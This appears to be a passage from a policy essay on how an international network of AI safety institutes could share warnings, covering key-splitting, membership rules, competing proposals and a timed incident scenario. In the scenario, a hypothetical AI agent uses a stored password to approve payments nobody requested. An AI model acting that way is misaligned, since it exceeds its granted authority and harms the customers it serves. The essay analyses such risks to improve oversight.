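Software security offers a precedent for a hold that ends automatically. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if attackers are already using it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. This tells users that a repair is coming, but it also tells attackers where to look. For an AI finding, a notice that named only a broad type of system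 would reduce that risk. No rule can force a hub to disclose a hold that nobody else knows about, but an official who concealed one would at least be breaking a written promise.

### The second hub and its copies

In the connections model, a second hub was worth adding even when the first was fairly reliable. But if the second hub held a readable copy of everything, attackers would have two equally good targets. The members could instead encrypt each technical record and use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 to split the key among five of them, so that any three together can open the record.

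Suppose each of the five offices has a 2% chance of a breach in a year and breaches are independent. The chance that an attacker collects three pieces is then about 0.008%, compared with 2% if one office holds the whole key. If each office is unreachable 10% of the time, members can still assemble three pieces 99% of the time. Real breaches may not be independent, especially if all five offices use the same software. The copies contain only what members deposit, so if a hub stopped sharing, they would preserve its old reports but not include new ones.

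Britain is still the obvious candidate, even though it depends on American models. AISI has often helped other countries set up similar institutes, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on plans to work with France, Germany and Canada.

Relaying messages and storing copies require no access to models, so Singapore or France, for example, could do both while Britain led the testing. Either would be less exposed than Britain to pressure within the Five Eyes, but would lack the alliance's secure lines. The main alternative would be a neutral secretariat. It would avoid favouring one government, but members would have to pay for it, find a host and trust its staff before it could hold any secrets.

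### Developers, new members and departures

If testers had to ask a developer's permission for each warning, the company with the most to lose from a warning could block it. Advance consent avoids this, but developers may then offer fewer models for testing. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) warned that companies might be less willing to allow voluntary testing if they knew more governments would see the results. Leaving the developer's name out of the warning should reduce this reluctance. A standard consent clause could also save negotiation, since Anthropic and OpenAI already work voluntarily with both AISI and CAISI, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

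A law that compelled developers to cooperate would remove the need for their consent, but Britain has no such law. The American government would also have to accept the clause, because it could otherwise forbid developers that had signed from honouring it. Testers need no special access to a model on public sale, so they can send their warning about it without the clause.

The network could admit any government that shows it can do the work by passing a security check and a drill. The charter of the Egmont Group (2025) similarly requires a new member to have a fully operating unit with the legal power to exchange information. Admitting only friends of the existing members would protect secrets but leave out countries that use the same models.

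The charter has two other provisions worth copying. Members decide by consensus, but the chair can rule that the group has dealt with an objection, so one government cannot block a decision indefinitely. The chair can also cut a member's access to the secure system in an emergency, and must report to the other members at once so they can confirm the decision. An AI network would need both, because a majority vote takes time to organise and a breach may have happened only hours earlier.

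Egmont excluded Nigeria from everything, which is a stronger penalty than withholding only the technical records. But a warning about hospital systems protects patients who had no part in their government's carelessness, and leaking it would do little harm.

The network needs a separate procedure for departing members because access tends to outlast the reason for it. The Compare the Cloud article *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, which found no standard procedure for withdrawing evaluators' access to models. Some evaluators may keep their access indefinitely. A departing member's accounts should close on a fixed day, while its duty to protect old secrets continues.

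The requirement that members give a year's notice before leaving comes from the nuclear convention. Letting members leave overnight would make it easier to recruit cautious governments, but the others could lose their hub in a crisis. A notice period doesn't fully protect them, since a government can stay a member on paper and share no information.

### Three proposals for AI

Adan and colleagues proposed tiers of membership before the Network's first meeting. Core members, with established AI safety bodies and strong cybersecurity, would vote and see all shared material. Associates would see some of it and join working groups without a vote. Observers, possibly including companies, would contribute to particular projects. A secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the US, and one to three rotating seats. This would create a multilateral core surrounded by less connected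 members, perhaps with a central clearing house for information.

Adan and colleagues recognised that some governments might resent their tier. A more practical difficulty is that tiers set access by member, whereas the draft rules set it by document. An associate whose power grid is at risk needs the warning as much as a core member does. Permanent British and American seats would also put two governments that could fail together at the centre. But tiers offer a way to include Chinese institutions, which the proposal would admit as associates or observers.

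*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for a threat fusion center, an office where analysts from the US government and American AI companies would combine what they know. It described the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went. The next crisis may concern biology, where attacks are rare, government and industry have no established way to share information, and much of the evidence about possible attackers is highly classified.

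*AI Integrity* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for the Department of Homeland Security, calling for an information sharing and analysis center that would connect developers, data center operators and security agencies. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed such a center for critical infrastructure that uses AI, but not for the companies that develop it.

Both would be domestic hubs with companies as their spokes. They would improve the US government's knowledge of risks, which is necessary before it can warn anyone. But foreign governments would depend on American officials to release the findings, and mixing test results with secret intelligence could make even harmless results harder to release. A British or Canadian liaison officer inside the center would help, as would a duty to write a version for partners alongside the secret one.

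In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed putting an international agency at the centre. It would grow out of the Network, check whether countries properly regulated frontier AI and eventually inspect data centres. Countries that failed its checks could not import the most advanced AI chips, a penalty that Egmont lacks. Such a hub would belong to all its members.

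Belfield expected this to take years or decades, and assumed that progress would continue to depend on enormous computing power. If developers found ways to train strong models with much less computing power, the chips would give the agency less influence. The governments that control chip exports, above all the US, could also decide whether the agency's penalties had any effect. An agency that inspects training would still need a separate duty to send warnings when a model already in use starts to misbehave.

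The three proposals could be combined. An American fusion center could supply one member with information, and an international agency could later hold the second hub's copies. Only Adan and colleagues' proposal could start with the existing Network and give small members a way to reach one another. A still narrower plan would rely on the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States, in which, according to the US Department of Commerce, the two governments promised to share vital information about models' capabilities and risks. The agreement could provide two members of a testing group, but on its own it would not get information to the other eight.

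### One incident in three networks

Suppose testers in Kenya find that an American company's AI agent sometimes uses a stored password to approve a transfer that nobody requested. Local firms use the agent to answer customers' questions about mobile payments. Firms in all the Network's member countries use the same agent.

The clearance times in this example are assumptions:

- Kenya needs 6 hours to write a warning and get an official's signature.
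- It needs another 24 hours to prepare a technical record for several readers, while the company marks its trade secrets.
- Another AI safety body needs 12 hours to read a report and assemble a team, then 36 hours to repeat the test.
- The US government needs 48 hours to clear a report for other countries.

In a pure hub-and-spoke network, Kenya sends everything to CAISI at hour 6. It can skip the 24 hours of preparation because it has only one reader. CAISI assembles a team, repeats the test and obtains clearance, so the other eight members hear at hour 102. In a fully multilateral network, Kenya prepares the full record and sends it to all nine other members at hour 30. In the mixed network, it sends all nine a short warning at hour 6, then sends the full record to a testing group (for example, the US, the UK, Japan and Singapore) at hour 30.

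| | Pure hub | Fully multilateral | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI hears | Hour 6 | Hour 30 | Hour 6 |
| The other eight members hear | Hour 102 | Hour 30 | Hour 6 |
| They learn that a second test agrees | Hour 102 | Hour 78 | Hour 78 |
| Offices with the technical record | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of a leak in a year, at 2% per office | 4.0% | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| If the hub is silent | The other eight hear nothing | They hear at hour 30 | They hear at hour 6, and of a second test at hour 78 |

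A hub could warn its members sooner than it does in this example. If CAISI passed on the warning before repeating the test and the US government cleared it in 4 hours, the other members would receive it at hour 22, sooner than in the multilateral network. A multilateral network could also send a short warning first, and would then differ from the mixed one mainly in how many offices hold the record. In any of these networks, a report that reaches an unstaffed office at six on Friday evening may wait 60 hours, until Monday morning.

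Nobody has checked the early warning, so it may be wrong. If a third of such warnings were wrong and the network sent twelve a year, operators would react to four false alarms a year. The warning should therefore recommend a step that operators can easily reverse, such as removing the agent's power to approve payments. They could restore that power at hour 78 if the second test found nothing.

A silent hub would still do some damage in the mixed network. The US government has more influence over the company than Kenya does, so a repair might take longer without US help. American officials might also ask Kenya to keep quiet, and a government that depends on American aid might agree. The draft rules forbid holding back a warning, which gives Kenyan officials a reason to refuse, but refusing would be safer for them if a second member had agreed in advance to co-sign the warning.

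### Signs that the rules are failing

Members can follow every rule and still send reports with nothing useful in them. The simplest check is to ask each recipient whether a report led it to do anything, such as repeat a test or alert an operator. An absence of reports is harder to interpret. Suppose the members together expect six reportable findings a year, arriving at random. A quarter with none would occur about 22% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a problem. Half a year with none would occur only 5% of the time, and members should then ask what their testers have been doing, particularly if newspapers have reported incidents during that period.

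Each member should record when a warning reached it and when the same information first became public. If most warnings arrive after the press reports, staff will start checking the news first. A shrinking gap between warning and publication may mean that someone is withholding information, but developers may also have started to publish sooner. Because there are only a handful of warnings a year, members should examine each late one instead of relying on the average.

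Side channels are harder to judge, because a mixed network is supposed to have bilateral links. Egmont members signed 23 bilateral arrangements in the week they suspended Nigeria, and nobody took the arrangements as a sign that the network was in decline. Such links are healthy when they add detail to a warning that every member has received, but they are a bad sign when the same two or three governments regularly act before the common warning goes out. Members could detect this pattern by comparing the dates on which their cyber defence agencies first told operators about a danger.

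Drills test whether members will respond to a warning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends joint drills and multilateral response plans for dangers from open-weight models, which no single government can recall. A hub that misses one drill may be short of staff, as CAISI has been for much of 2026. If it misses two in a row, or sends someone without the authority to release a report, the other members should run the next drill without it and have the second hub send the warnings.
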